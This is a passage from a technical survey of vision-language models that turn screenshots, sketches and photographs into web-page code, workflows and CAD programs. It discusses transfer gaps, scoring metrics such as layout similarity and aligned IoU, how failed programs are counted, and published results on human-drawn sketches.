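The transfer gap can be misleading on its own. Suppose fine-tuning raises the familiar score from 0.5 to 0.9 and the unfamiliar score from 0.4 to 0.6. The gap triples, from 0.1 to 0.3, although the model improved on both kinds of input. The gain retained is 0.5, because the unfamiliar score rose half as much as the familiar score.

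Bechard and colleagues report enough scores to calculate both quantities for Pixtral-12B, an open VLM, though not on matched inputs. The scores measure similarity to the correct workflow on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pixtral-12B | Familiar pictures | Screenshots from the other platform |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.632 | 0.266 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.952 | 0.180 |
| Change | +0.320 | −0.086 |

The gap after fine-tuning is 0.772 and the gain retained is −0.27. Pixtral's score on the screenshots fell to 0.180 after fine-tuning. Without the base model's score, 0.180 would only suggest that the screenshots are hard, which they are, since GPT-4o scored just 0.259. When the score ignores the detailed settings of each action, however, Pixtral improves slightly on the screenshots, from 0.193 to 0.213, and the gain retained is 0.06.

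Effective robustness is useful for comparing models that differ in overall ability. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers and found that accuracy on the standard test photographs predicted accuracy on newly collected ones very well. A better model usually does better on both. They therefore measured how far a model exceeds the prediction:

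$$\rho = S^{U} - \beta(S^{F}), \qquad \beta(x) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w \operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, expit is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of a line fitted to ordinary models. In their example, one model scores 0.80 on familiar images and 0.75 on unfamiliar ones, and another scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second scores slightly higher on unfamiliar images, but its score drops by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the first. If the fitted line had $w = 1$ and $b = -0.8$, the predicted scores on unfamiliar images would be 0.64 for the first model and 0.80 for the second, so their effective robustness would be +0.11 and −0.04.

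A change can produce a positive value even if it lowers both scores, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the change in the score on unfamiliar inputs. For fine-tuning, this is the numerator of the gain retained.

Effective robustness has been of little use for image-to-code models so far, because fitting the line takes dozens of comparable models. The result also depends on which inputs count as familiar. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. Each group looked more robust than the other when the familiar test set came from the other group's training source, because it scored lower on that set and was therefore predicted to score lower on unfamiliar images.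 Shi and colleagues solved this by basing the prediction on both familiar scores. A fair comparison between a model tuned on WebSight and one tuned on real pages would likewise need a familiar test set for each.

### Scores for web pages

All these quantities depend on the score $S$. Comparing the generated code with the reference code works badly for web pages, because different code can produce the same page and a small slip can ruin it. Si and colleagues therefore render the output and compare screenshots. Software detects blocks of text in both and pairs them up by their wording. Five scores follow:

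| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Block match | Area of the paired blocks, divided by the area of all blocks, counting both pages |
| Text | Twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by their total number of characters |
| Position | 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the blocks' centres, whichever is larger, with the page's width and height set to 1 |
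| Colour | Similarity of the text colours, from a standard formula for how different two colours look to people |
| CLIP | Similarity of CLIP's feature vectors for the two screenshots, after software has painted over the text |

In symbols, if $A_{\text{paired}}$ is the total area of the paired blocks on both pages and $A_{\text{unpaired}}$ the total area of the blocks without a partner, block match is

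$$\frac{A_{\text{paired}}}{A_{\text{paired}} + A_{\text{unpaired}}}$$

The block-match score falls when a generated page leaves out blocks from the original or adds ones that weren't there. The text, position and colour scores average only over blocks that have been paired between the two pages, so a page that reproduces one heading perfectly and omits everything else could get full marks on all three.

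CLIP similarity covers the whole page but barely separates good outputs from bad ones, even when their content differs greatly. In one of Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 93.0 out of 100 for block match and the open model Idefics2-8B scored 12.3, but their CLIP similarity scores were 90.4 and 78.4.

Li and colleagues average the five scores into one number, visual similarity, but do not use it when a model receives only a sketch. A squiggle stands for text without giving the words, so the output's blocks have little chance of matching the reference's. Their alternative, layout similarity, ignores wording and style. It sorts the parts of a page into types such as text blocks, images, navigation bars and buttons. For each type $c$, it compares the area $A_c$ that the type covers on the reference page with the area $A'_c$ on the generated page:

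$$\text{IoU}(c) = \frac{|A'_c \cap A_c|}{|A'_c \cup A_c|}, \qquad \text{layout similarity} = \sum_{c} \frac{|A'_c| + |A_c|}{\sum_{k} \left(|A'_k| + |A_k|\right)} \times \text{IoU}(c)$$

Suppose text covers 400 units of area on each page and the two areas overlap by 200. Together they cover 600, so the IoU for text is 200/600, or 1/3. An image covers 100 units on each page, but the two areas don't overlap, so its IoU is 0. Text accounts for 800 of the 1,000 units covered on the two pages and images for 200, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The layout similarity is $0.8 \times 1/3 + 0.2 \times 0$, or about 0.27.

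If the generated page had left out the image, text would account for 800 of 900 units and the score would rise to 0.30. A model can therefore get a higher layout similarity score by omitting an element than by misplacing it. Small shifts also lower the score more for thin elements. A one-line caption that sits one line too low has no overlap with the reference, although most people would call the layout the same.

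Layout similarity ranks models much as people do. Li and colleagues asked people to judge 50 outputs from each of ten models. A straight-line fit to the models' average layout similarity accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the share of outputs people found satisfactory ($r^2$ = 0.87). The agreement was much weaker on single outputs, so the score is better suited to averages over many pages than to judging one page. When annotators chose the better of two versions of the same page, the score matched their choice 69.2 per cent of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 65.8 per cent of the time, so the score did about as well as another person would.

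### Scores for workflows and solids

A workflow has a natural tree structure, with the actions inside a loop or condition as its branches. Tree edit distance (TED) is the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one tree into another. Bechard and colleagues convert it into a similarity between the generated workflow $F$ and the reference $F_r$:

$$\text{FlowSim} = 1 - \frac{\text{TED}(F, F_r)}{|F| + |F_r|}$$

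The denominator counts the nodes in both trees. If the reference has ten nodes and the output leaves out one, the score is $1 - 1/19$, or 0.95.

A poor output can still score fairly high on this scale. If every edit counts as one, an output with the right shape but all ten labels wrong needs ten relabellings and scores $1 - 10/20 = 0.5$. Bechard and colleagues give changes to actions more weight than changes to settings, so the exact minimum in their results may differ. But before fine-tuning, Pixtral scored 0.632 while naming the right trigger only 8.8 per cent of the time. For this reason, they report the trigger separately, along with component match, which is the number of components the two workflows share divided by the number that appear in either.

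These scores also reflect whether a model knows the platform's exact action names, as well as how well it reads the image. A model that writes "create_user" gets no credit for that action if the platform's name is "create_a_user". Fine-tuning teaches these names, so part of the gain on familiar inputs comes from learning them rather than from reading images better.

For solids, Doris and colleagues align the two shapes before calculating IoU. They move each solid's centre to the origin and divide its coordinates by the root-mean-square distance of its material from the centre:

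$$\mathbf{x} \;\mapsto\; \frac{\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{I}) / (2V)}}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the centre, $\mathbf{I}$ the matrix of inertia and $V$ the volume. They then line up the solids' principal axes, which is possible in four ways, and keep the highest IoU. A part of the wrong size or lying on its side loses nothing, which is reasonable because a single picture does not reveal the size. Wrong proportions do lower the score.

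Aligned IoU is high even for compact shapes that differ. A ball compared with a cube scores about 0.72, more than CAD-Coder's average of 0.675 on its own test set. Aligned IoU also gives little weight to small features. Omitting a bolt hole that makes up 1 per cent of the volume lowers the score by about 0.01, even if the part is useless without the hole.

Earlier work on similar CAD data mostly used Chamfer distance. Software scatters points over the two shapes, giving the sets $P$ and $Q$, and measures how far each point is from the nearest one on the other shape. A common form is

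$$\text{CD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \min_{q \in Q} \lVert p - q \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \min_{p \in P} \lVert p - q \rVert^2$$

A score of zero is a perfect match, and there is no fixed upper limit. The usual preparation moves each shape's lowest corner to the origin and scales its largest coordinate to 1. Doris and colleagues object that one stray pin can then shrink and shift the rest of an otherwise correct part.

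Comparing the numbers in two CAD programs avoids geometry, but Sun and colleagues show that a model can score well by guessing values common in the dataset.

### Outputs that do not run

A program that fails to run produces no page or solid to score. The invalid rate measures how often this happens. Evaluators also have to decide how to treat these failures when they average the scores, and their choice can change which model scores highest.

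Suppose models A and B each process 60 simple parts and 40 complex ones. Model B does worse than A on both kinds, and 30 of its programs for complex parts fail to run.

| | IoU on simple parts | IoU on complex parts | Average over programs that run | Average with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 (60 run) | 0.40 (40 run) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.75 (60 run) | 0.35 (10 run) | 0.69 | 0.49 |

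Model B looks better in the third column because its failures removed the hardest parts from its average.

Doris and colleagues averaged IoU only over programs that ran. This raises the scores of models whose programs sometimes failed, but CAD-Coder leads either way because all its programs ran. GPT-4.5 scored 0.524 and GPT-o1 scored 0.494, but counting failures as 0 would narrow the gap, with scores of 0.440 and 0.435. Failures also seem to concentrate on hard cases. The version of CAD-Coder built on Qwen2.5-Coder produced five invalid programs in a hundred, all for relatively complex parts, because it reached the length limit in the middle of a command.

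*Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) gives failures a score of 0 and also reports the share of outputs that rendered. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When step-by-step reasoning was switched on in a large Qwen model, the share that rendered fell from 87.9 to 81.6 per cent, but the overall score rose from 2.41 to 3.00 out of 5.

For a transfer test, the safest choice is to count invalid outputs as 0 in all four averages and report the invalid rate alongside them. If unfamiliar pictures cause more invalid outputs, averaging only the valid ones will understate the transfer gap.

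### Human ratings and automatic judges

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human ratings, because people can notice errors that no formula covers. Periasami and colleagues had four annotators rate 180 reconstructions of charts, diagrams, documents and 3D scenes from 0 to 5. They calculated how well automatic scores correlated with the average rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

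| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| SSIM (compares local patterns of pixels) | −0.05 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.44 |
| DreamSim (a learned measure of visual similarity) | 0.69 |
| VLM judge with general instructions | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| VLM judge with a marking scheme for each dataset | 0.84 to 0.85 |

A VLM judge is a second model that looks at both pictures and scores the output. Periasami and colleagues tested two such judges by adding one deliberate error to each of 71 good reconstructions. One judge lowered its score for the affected category in 65 cases, and the other in 68. Both did worst on geometry, where they missed errors such as a shortened side. A judge is itself a VLM, so it may also have trouble with unfamiliar pictures. Comparing the output with a clean reference rendering, instead of the user's photograph or sketch, would reduce that risk.

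### One sketch, many correct pages

A screenshot shows nearly everything about how a page looks, but a sketch leaves out the colours, fonts, wording and exact sizes. Li and colleagues note that even human experts often could not reproduce the intended page from a sketch. Many different pages would satisfy the person who drew it, but the test compares each output with only one page.

Scoring a model's output against the original page penalises good answers. If a photograph takes up 40 per cent of the original page's width but the person sketching it draws the box at 50 per cent, a model that follows the sketch exactly will score lower on overlap. The original is also not necessarily the better page. When Si and colleagues showed people real pages beside GPT-4V's versions without saying which was which, people preferred GPT-4V's design in 64 per cent of cases.

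Sketches leave out some of the information in a screenshot, so the highest achievable score on them is below 1, and the missing information accounts for part of any transfer gap between the two. Taori and colleagues could rule out this explanation for one set of photographs because people classified them about as accurately as the originals. An equivalent check for sketches would be to have web developers build pages from the same sketches and score their work. If the developers averaged 0.5, a model that scored 0.45 would be doing well.

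Layout similarity reduces the problem by ignoring what a sketch cannot show. Another remedy is to supply missing information, as Li and colleagues did in a second version of their test by also giving the model all the text on the page. Raters could also compare the output with the sketch instead of the hidden original. For workflows, where several answers can also be valid, Bechard and colleagues suggest running the generated workflow and checking what it does.

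### Choosing when to stop training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and usually choose one by its validation loss, which is the training loss calculated on held-out pairs. Sightseer's validation loss kept falling without better results on websites that looked unlike its training pages, so Laurençon and colleagues chose the checkpoint by eye. Their validation pages came from the same process as the training pages, and the loss compares the output with one particular script, so it could keep falling as the model learned patterns specific to WebSight in finer detail.

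Validation loss can also rise while a model gets better at its task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports on language models fine-tuned for multi-step tasks. In 10 of 11 runs, the validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the training data, but the best checkpoint always came from the third pass or later. Scoring complete outputs is more direct, though the benefit may be small. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), choosing checkpoints by their generated answers beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 to 0.85 percentage points, but the results were inconclusive on whether it beat keeping the last checkpoint. Neither study tested unfamiliar pictures, for which the loss is less likely to be a good guide.

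Laurençon and colleagues could have measured transfer, instead of relying on impressions, by testing on a held-out set of sketches or photographs with known answers. Scoring each checkpoint on that set would also have shown whether later checkpoints got worse on pages unlike the training images or just stopped improving. If the set is used to choose the best checkpoint, the final result needs a second set, because the chosen checkpoint's score on the first will overstate its performance.

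### How many unfamiliar inputs a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test inputs as a random sample of all the inputs a model might meet. If the scores on $n$ independent inputs have a standard deviation $s$, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is

$$\bar{S} \pm 1.96 \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An interval of $\pm h$ therefore requires $n = (1.96\,s/h)^2$ inputs. *WebCode2M* lists spreads of 0.14 to 0.28 for the visual scores of Si and colleagues' fine-tuned model. If these are standard deviations, the numbers needed are:

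| Standard deviation | Inputs for ±0.05 | Inputs for ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 31 | 189 |
| 0.20 | 62 | 385 |
| 0.28 | 121 | 753 |

About a hundred inputs are enough to detect a large drop in score, but detecting a difference of a few hundredths takes several hundred. Estimating invalid rates also takes large samples. All of CAD-Coder's 100 test programs ran, but with a true invalid rate of 3 per cent, all 100 would still run about one time in twenty.

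Several sketches of one page are not independent inputs, because a hard page tends to be hard in every version. With $m$ sketches per page and a correlation $r$ between their scores, the confidence interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}$. Three sketches of each of 50 pages, with a correlation of 0.5, give as much information as 75 independent sketches. Miller found that the correct interval for one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage, was three times as wide as an interval that treats the questions as independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes these corrections.

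Matched inputs help in the opposite way. When a base model and its fine-tuned version process the same images, or one model processes two versions of the same objects, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the paired scores. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, 62 matched pairs measure a difference to within ±0.05. Two unrelated sets of 62 would give ±0.07.

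Gain retained takes even more data to estimate, because it is one difference (the change on unfamiliar inputs) divided by another (the gain on familiar inputs). Pixtral's gain on familiar inputs is 0.32, so an uncertainty of ±0.05 in its change on unfamiliar inputs is enough by itself to make gain retained uncertain by ±16 percentage points.

By this standard, the 60 screenshots from the other workflow platform are barely enough. Bechard and colleagues give margins of at most 0.007 for Pixtral's scores on them, but these come from running the model three times on the same screenshots, so they don't include the variation expected from choosing a different 60. If the standard deviation of the change is about 0.2, the 95 per cent interval is ±0.05. Pixtral's fall of 0.086 is then probably real, while its rise of 0.020 under the other scoring rule could easily be chance. For the five printed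 parts that Doris and colleagues photographed, the same assumption gives an interval of about ±0.18, which is too wide for a useful estimate of the loss.

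## From rendered pictures to hand-drawn sketches

People sketch a web page or a part before it exists, so they have no screenshot or photograph to give a model. Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD*, point out that most work on turning images into CAD programs assumes a finished design, because it starts from renderings, photographs or 3D scans. A sketch looks very different from a rendered training picture, and no model can recover everything the sketch leaves out.

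### What a sketch leaves out and what it adds

A sketch of a page leaves out colours, exact sizes and most of the wording, and it adds uneven strokes, handwriting and drawing conventions such as crossed boxes for images and curly lines for text.

The missing information varies in how well a model can make up for it:

| Missing from the sketch | What a model can do with the image alone |
|---|---|
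| Colours and fonts | Choose a style that suits the page, but not find the one the user had in mind |
| Wording | Insert placeholder text, or invent text to go with a legible heading |
| Exact sizes | Estimate proportions from uneven strokes; the scale stays unknown |
| The back or inside of a part | Guess from symmetry or from what similar parts usually look like |
| The order of construction steps | Choose any order that builds the same shape |

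The last loss is harmless to the user, though it will still lower a score that compares programs step by step. The others can make the output wrong even when the model reads every stroke correctly. For example, a drawing that shows only the front view of a plate looks the same whether the plate is 10 or 20 millimetres thick. If the model answers 10 and the designer meant 20, the IoU is 0.5. Training on more sketches can teach the model which thickness is more common, but it can't teach it how thick this plate is.

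### Two early examples

The first signs that fine-tuned models could handle sketches were single examples from 2024. Sightseer, trained only on WebSight's clean screenshots, turned a hand-drawn sketch of a website into working HTML. OpenECAD, a small VLM fine-tuned for CAD, produced a CAD program from a hand drawing.

These examples show that the transfer is possible but not how often it succeeds, and people who pick one example for a paper tend to pick a good one. Laurençon and colleagues introduce the sketch as a sign of Sightseer's versatility, but in their results they say that the model only "sometimes" generalises to websites that look very different from its training data. They also list designs far from the training data among the inputs it struggled with.

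### A thousand sets of human drawings

*OrthoLatentCAD* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on a much larger scale. Its dataset, Hand2CAD, pairs CAD programs with front, right and top views of each part. Like GenCAD-Code, it uses public Onshape designs built only from flat outlines and extrusions. Software made 215,000 sets of drawings by tracing each part's visible edges in black strokes, optionally with small wobbles.

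Twenty participants with CAD training drew another 1,000 sets by hand. Each participant looked at renderings of 50 parts from the held-out test data and drew the three views of each part. Zhou and colleagues used these drawings only for testing.

The training pictures are therefore already imitation sketches, and the test measures how well the model handles the change from simulated to real drawings. That change would be larger for a model trained on shaded renderings.

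Each of the four systems in the comparison combines DINOv2, a frozen vision encoder, with a decoder that Zhou and colleagues trained only to write CAD commands. None is a full VLM. The decoders have no general language or coding ability, so the results are evidence about how well a model reads drawings, not about what fine-tuning does to a pretrained language model.

The best system, also called OrthoLatentCAD, learns in two stages. The first stage uses no pictures. A program encoder compresses each correct program into $z$, a list of 64 vectors with 512 numbers each, and the decoder learns to rebuild the program from $z$. Zhou and colleagues then freeze both. In the second stage, a new network takes DINOv2's features for the drawings and predicts the same 64 vectors. With $\hat{z}$ for the prediction, the loss is

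$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert^2}{64 \times 512} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{commands}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{parameters}}$$

The first term penalises wrong vectors, and the other two penalise wrong commands and wrong numbers in the decoded program. The weight $\lambda$ is 2 for the first five passes through the data and 0.5 after that.

The new network also passes information between vertical lines in the front view of an engineering drawing and the matching lines in the top view. Both views show the part's width, so each pair of matching lines cuts through the same slice of the part.

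In the table, the first number in each cell is the score on software-made drawings and the second is the score on human ones.

| System | Command accuracy (%) | Parameter accuracy (%) | Invalid rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted DeepCAD | 76.4 → 62.3 | 69.2 → 54.1 | 57.2 → 55.2 |
| Hand2CAD baseline | 83.1 → 78.4 | 75.0 → 69.7 | 42.4 → 48.7 |
| Drawing2CAD-Raster | 84.2 → 79.8 | 74.3 → 73.1 | 36.4 → 43.5 |
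| OrthoLatentCAD | 89.0 → 84.2 | 81.0 → 76.0 | 26.2 → 39.8 |

Command accuracy is the share of positions in the program where the model chose the right type of command, such as a line or an extrusion. The measure is strict because one extra line near the start can shift every later command out of position. Parameter accuracy is measured on the numbers, but only at positions where the command is right.

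OrthoLatentCAD's command accuracy fell by 4.8 points on hand-drawn sketches. With only a software-made front view, the same system reached 85.2 per cent accuracy and an invalid rate of 34.6 per cent. Three human drawings of a part therefore gave slightly worse results than one software-made drawing, even though they contain far more information about its shape.

The invalid rate rose much more than command accuracy fell. Zhou and colleagues explain that an outline has to close exactly before software can extrude it, so a small error in one number can break the whole program. If a program can break in 20 places, and each breaks 1.5 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of programs fail. At 2.5 per cent, about 40 per cent fail. These probabilities are invented, but they show that one extra error per hundred places would be enough to explain the rise.

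OrthoLatentCAD's command accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Drawing2CAD-Raster's on software-made drawings and 4.4 points higher on human-made ones. Its invalid rate was 10.2 points lower on the software-made drawings but only 3.7 points lower on the human-made ones. Much of its improvement in producing programs that run was therefore specific to the kind of drawing it was trained on.

The adapted DeepCAD lost 14.1 points of command accuracy, about three times as much as the others. It averages the features of the three views into one vector before it predicts anything, which loses the information about which view each feature came from. The other systems keep the views separate, which probably makes them less sensitive to an odd stroke in one view. DeepCAD's programs ran about as often as before, so its invalid rate did not rise, but they described the wrong part more often. The invalid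 rate alone can therefore hide a large loss of accuracy.

With 1,000 drawing sets, the margin of error on an invalid rate near 40 per cent is about 3 percentage points. That assumes the drawings are independent, but each participant made 50. If the results for one person's drawings were correlated at even 0.05, the margin would grow to nearly 6 points. OrthoLatentCAD's rise of 13.6 points would still be clear, but its remaining lead of 3.7 points over Drawing2CAD-Raster could be due to chance.

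The two-stage design also helps locate the errors. Given the correct $z$, the decoder rebuilt 98.7 per cent of held-out programs exactly. Nearly all the errors on drawings must therefore start with a wrong $\hat{z}$, meaning that the system misread the picture. The decoder may then increase the error, because it trained only on vectors from real programs, not slightly wrong ones.

The participants had CAD training and copied finished parts under controlled conditions. A designer still working out an idea would probably draw less consistent views, so the loss in normal use could be larger.

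### Fine-tuned VLMs on human sketches of parts

Zhang, Li and Zhou ran a similar test with VLMs. Their dataset, HiCAD, has 82,075 training parts and 4,015 test parts. Each part comes with a CadQuery program, a text description and one software-made sketch, which shows the visible edges with some random jitter. The sketch omits hidden edges because few people would draw them. For the test on hand-drawn sketches, Zhang and colleagues picked 100 test parts at random, rendered them and asked volunteers to sketch them.

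Their model, also called HiCAD, starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM with 4 billion weights. They kept the vision encoder frozen, fine-tuned the connector and the language model, and then added a round of reinforcement learning. They also trained CAD-Coder and Cadrille, another CAD model, on the same data. They tested three general models without training them on this data, but included two solved examples in each prompt.

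The published IoU averages must leave out the programs that failed to run. On human sketches, 87 per cent of Cadrille's programs failed, yet its average IoU was 0.177. If failures had counted as 0, the average could not have been higher than 0.13. The last column of the table corrects for this by multiplying each IoU by the share of programs that ran. Each cell again gives the result for software-made sketches first and human sketches second.

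| Model | IoU of programs that ran | Invalid rate (%) | IoU with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCAD | 0.695 → 0.433 | 0.4 → 3 | 0.692 → 0.420 |
| CAD-Coder, retrained | 0.489 → 0.357 | 4.0 → 8 | 0.470 → 0.329 |
| Cadrille, retrained | 0.665 → 0.177 | 9.4 → 87 | 0.603 → 0.023 |
| GPT-4o | 0.205 → 0.079 | 7.0 → 20 | 0.191 → 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.237 → 0.095 | 19.6 → 36 | 0.191 → 0.061 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.195 → 0.081 | 15.8 → 66 | 0.164 → 0.028 |

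HiCAD's score fell by about two-fifths on human sketches, although the model had trained on imitations of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest more realistic synthetic sketches as one remedy. Freezing the vision encoder did not prevent the loss. Similarly, linear probing on frozen features gained almost nothing on ImageNet-Sketch.

A good score on software-made sketches is evidently a poor guide to performance on human ones. Cadrille shows this most clearly. It came close to HiCAD and scored well above CAD-Coder on software-made sketches, but almost stopped working on human sketches, while CAD-Coder kept 70 per cent of its score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias between synthetic and real sketches, but do not explain why it affected Cadrille so much more.

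The general models, which had not been fine-tuned, also lost most of their scores. The human sketches must therefore be harder in themselves, or less informative, at least for these models, so it is difficult to say how much of HiCAD's drop comes from its training on software-made pictures.

Gain retained would help here, but it requires scores for Qwen3-VL-4B before fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. A rough estimate is still possible. If the base model would have scored 0 on both kinds of sketch, HiCAD retained 61 per cent of its gain. If the base model would have done as well as GPT-4o, it retained

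$$\frac{0.420 - 0.063}{0.692 - 0.191} \approx 0.71$$

So about two-thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning probably carried over to human sketches. With 100 sketches and a standard deviation of 0.25, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.05, which is small compared with HiCAD's drop. The comparison is inexact, however, because the human sketches cover 100 parts, while HiCAD's score on software-made sketches comes from the full test set and GPT-4o's from a random 500 parts of that set.

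### Adding a description in words

HiCAD did much better when it received a full text description along with the sketch:

| Input to HiCAD | IoU with software-made sketches | IoU with human sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch only | 0.695 | 0.433 |
| Sketch and full text | 0.809 | 0.734 |
| Full text only (no sketch) | 0.743 | 0.743 |

Zhang and colleagues take the higher score as evidence that text makes a sketch less ambiguous. The last row suggests a simpler explanation: HiCAD may have relied almost entirely on the text when the sketch looked unfamiliar. Text alone gave an IoU of 0.743 on the full test set, so adding a human sketch brought no visible benefit, while adding a software-made sketch raised the IoU by 0.066. Relying on the text would be sensible, but it would not show that HiCAD had learned to interpret the sketch.

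The descriptions were also unusually helpful. The VLM Qwen3-VL-32B wrote them from the correct program, a rendering and measurements of the part. A designer with only a rough idea could rarely provide all of that. Zhang and colleagues also trained HiCAD on descriptions with some sentences removed, which are closer to what a user might type. They report no scores for these partial descriptions with human sketches.

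Still, a few written dimensions can supply what a drawing lacks. In the plate example, typing "20 mm thick" would remove an error that no vision encoder could fix.

### Sketches of web pages

The largest set of human sketches matched to web pages is still the one Li and colleagues collected in 2024, with 731 sketches of 484 real pages. They screened 723 people and chose 21 based on their interface design experience and three sample drawings. The sketches follow standard conventions, so they are probably tidier than an average user's.

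Li and colleagues tested ten general models, none of them fine-tuned for the task. Some of the scores for layout similarity, which measures how well the areas of text, images and other elements overlap with those of the original page, were:

| Model (2024) | Layout similarity, sketch only (out of 100) | Layout similarity, sketch and page text | Outputs that people found satisfactory, sketch only (%) |
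|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6 | 22.3 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 21.3 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.3 | 18.7 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.3 | 17.5 | 6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 10.1 | 4.0 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-8B | 6.7 | 8.0 | 0 |

Every model in the table is long out of date, so these numbers are of historical interest. The scores are low partly because layout similarity heavily penalises small shifts.

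Adding the page's text to the sketch barely changed the layouts of the strongest models, which could apparently work out the structure from the drawing. Claude 3 Haiku improved a lot, perhaps because the text gave it clues about the sections of the page. InternVL2-8B got worse. It produced correctly formatted HTML 98 per cent of the time with the sketch alone, but only 39 per cent of the time with the text, because it kept repeating content without finishing the page.

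Li and colleagues also let models ask for the missing information. A language model with access to the original page played the user and answered one question per round. On average, a model's question raised layout similarity by 0.74 points but lowered visual similarity, which also covers text and colours, by 1.12. When professional designers wrote the questions, the same models gained 1.49 points in layout similarity and 0.58 in visual similarity per question. The designers tended to ask about general style and layout, while the models often asked where a particular piece of text should go, or something irrelevant. The answers could clearly help, but the models of 2024 were bad at working out what to ask. Seven of the eight designers Li and colleagues interviewed still preferred a model that asks questions to one that waits for corrections.

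*WebMMU* (2025) tests models on pages in English, Spanish, German and French. Its 436 design tasks mix hand-drawn wireframes with digital mockups, all based on real websites. GPT-4o rated each generated page from 1 to 5 on how well its layout, spacing and alignment matched the input drawing, not the original page.

The best general models, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored above 4 on simple designs, but the top score on complex designs was 3.4. The best open model, InternVL2.5-38B, scored 2.98 on complex designs. Size made a large difference among open models. Qwen2-VL scored 1.90 overall with 7 billion weights and 3.39 with 72 billion.

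The complex designs contain more elements, often nested, and some have written notes such as the width of a button. They give a model more information than the simple designs but also require a longer and more intricate page, so the lower scores are mostly due to content. *WebMMU* does not report separate scores for the hand-drawn wireframes, so it can't show how much worse models do on them than on clean mockups. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's ratings (rank correlation 0.43), so small differences between models mean little.

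### Fine-tuned models against general ones

Fine-tuned models have done much better than general models on sketches of 3D parts. HiCAD's IoU on human sketches was more than six times that of the best general model when failures are counted as 0. But the general models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, are several generations behind those available at the end of 2026, so the size of the advantage today is unknown.

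The test may also have disadvantaged the general models. For inputs with a sketch, software chose the two examples in the prompt by comparing the user's sketch with software-made ones. A human sketch could easily bring up examples of unrelated parts. This would help explain why GPT-4o's IoU was 0.476 from text alone but only 0.188 when it received a human sketch as well.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SketchAgent*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B to turn sketches of flowcharts, graphs and similar diagrams into code. The paper's title refers to hand-drawn sketches, but both the training and test pictures are finished diagrams from which software removed the colours and fine details. On a measure of whether the first program works, the fine-tuned model scored 78.5 per cent without any outside checks, compared with 52.4 for the base model and 66.1 for GLM-4V-Plus, the best general model. This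 gain is on familiar inputs, so it is not evidence about real pencil drawings.

Calò and De Russis (2025), in *Advancing Code Generation from Visual Designs through Transformer-Based Architectures and Specialized Datasets*, built a web dataset that comes closer to hand-drawn sketches. They replaced each button, image or text block in generated web pages with a drawing of one from an existing collection, which gave them 9,789 sketched pages. The elements look hand-drawn, but they are exactly where they were on the original page. A person sketching a whole page would also get the spacing and alignment wrong. The test pages again come from the same process as the training pages.

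No test has yet compared fine-tuned and general models on the same human sketches of web pages. The results for 3D parts do not show which would do better, because fine-tuning improved more than those models' ability to read sketches. GPT-4o was poor at the task even with clean, software-made sketches, reaching an IoU of only 0.19. General models have been trained on far more HTML than CadQuery and already write good pages from simple designs, so they have less to gain from fine-tuning on rendered pages. Until someone runs the comparison, a current general model is probably the better choice for a page sketch.

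## From generated pages and diagrams to real ones

Real web pages differ from WebSight's mostly in content. People designed them with their own tools and habits, and some are not in English.

### Two models trained on WebSight

In 2024, Si and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models on their 484 real pages. They had trained the first, Design2Code-18B, on a fifth of WebSight's first version. The second was WebSight VLM-8B, a predecessor of Sightseer that Hugging Face had trained on all of it. The table gives some of the scores out of 100 when each model received a page's screenshot and a single request for code.

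| Model (2024) | Block match | Text | Position | Colour | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.2 | 97.5 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 80.2 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 84.4 |
| Design2Code-18B, fine-tuned | 78.5 | 96.4 | 74.3 | 67.0 | 85.8 |
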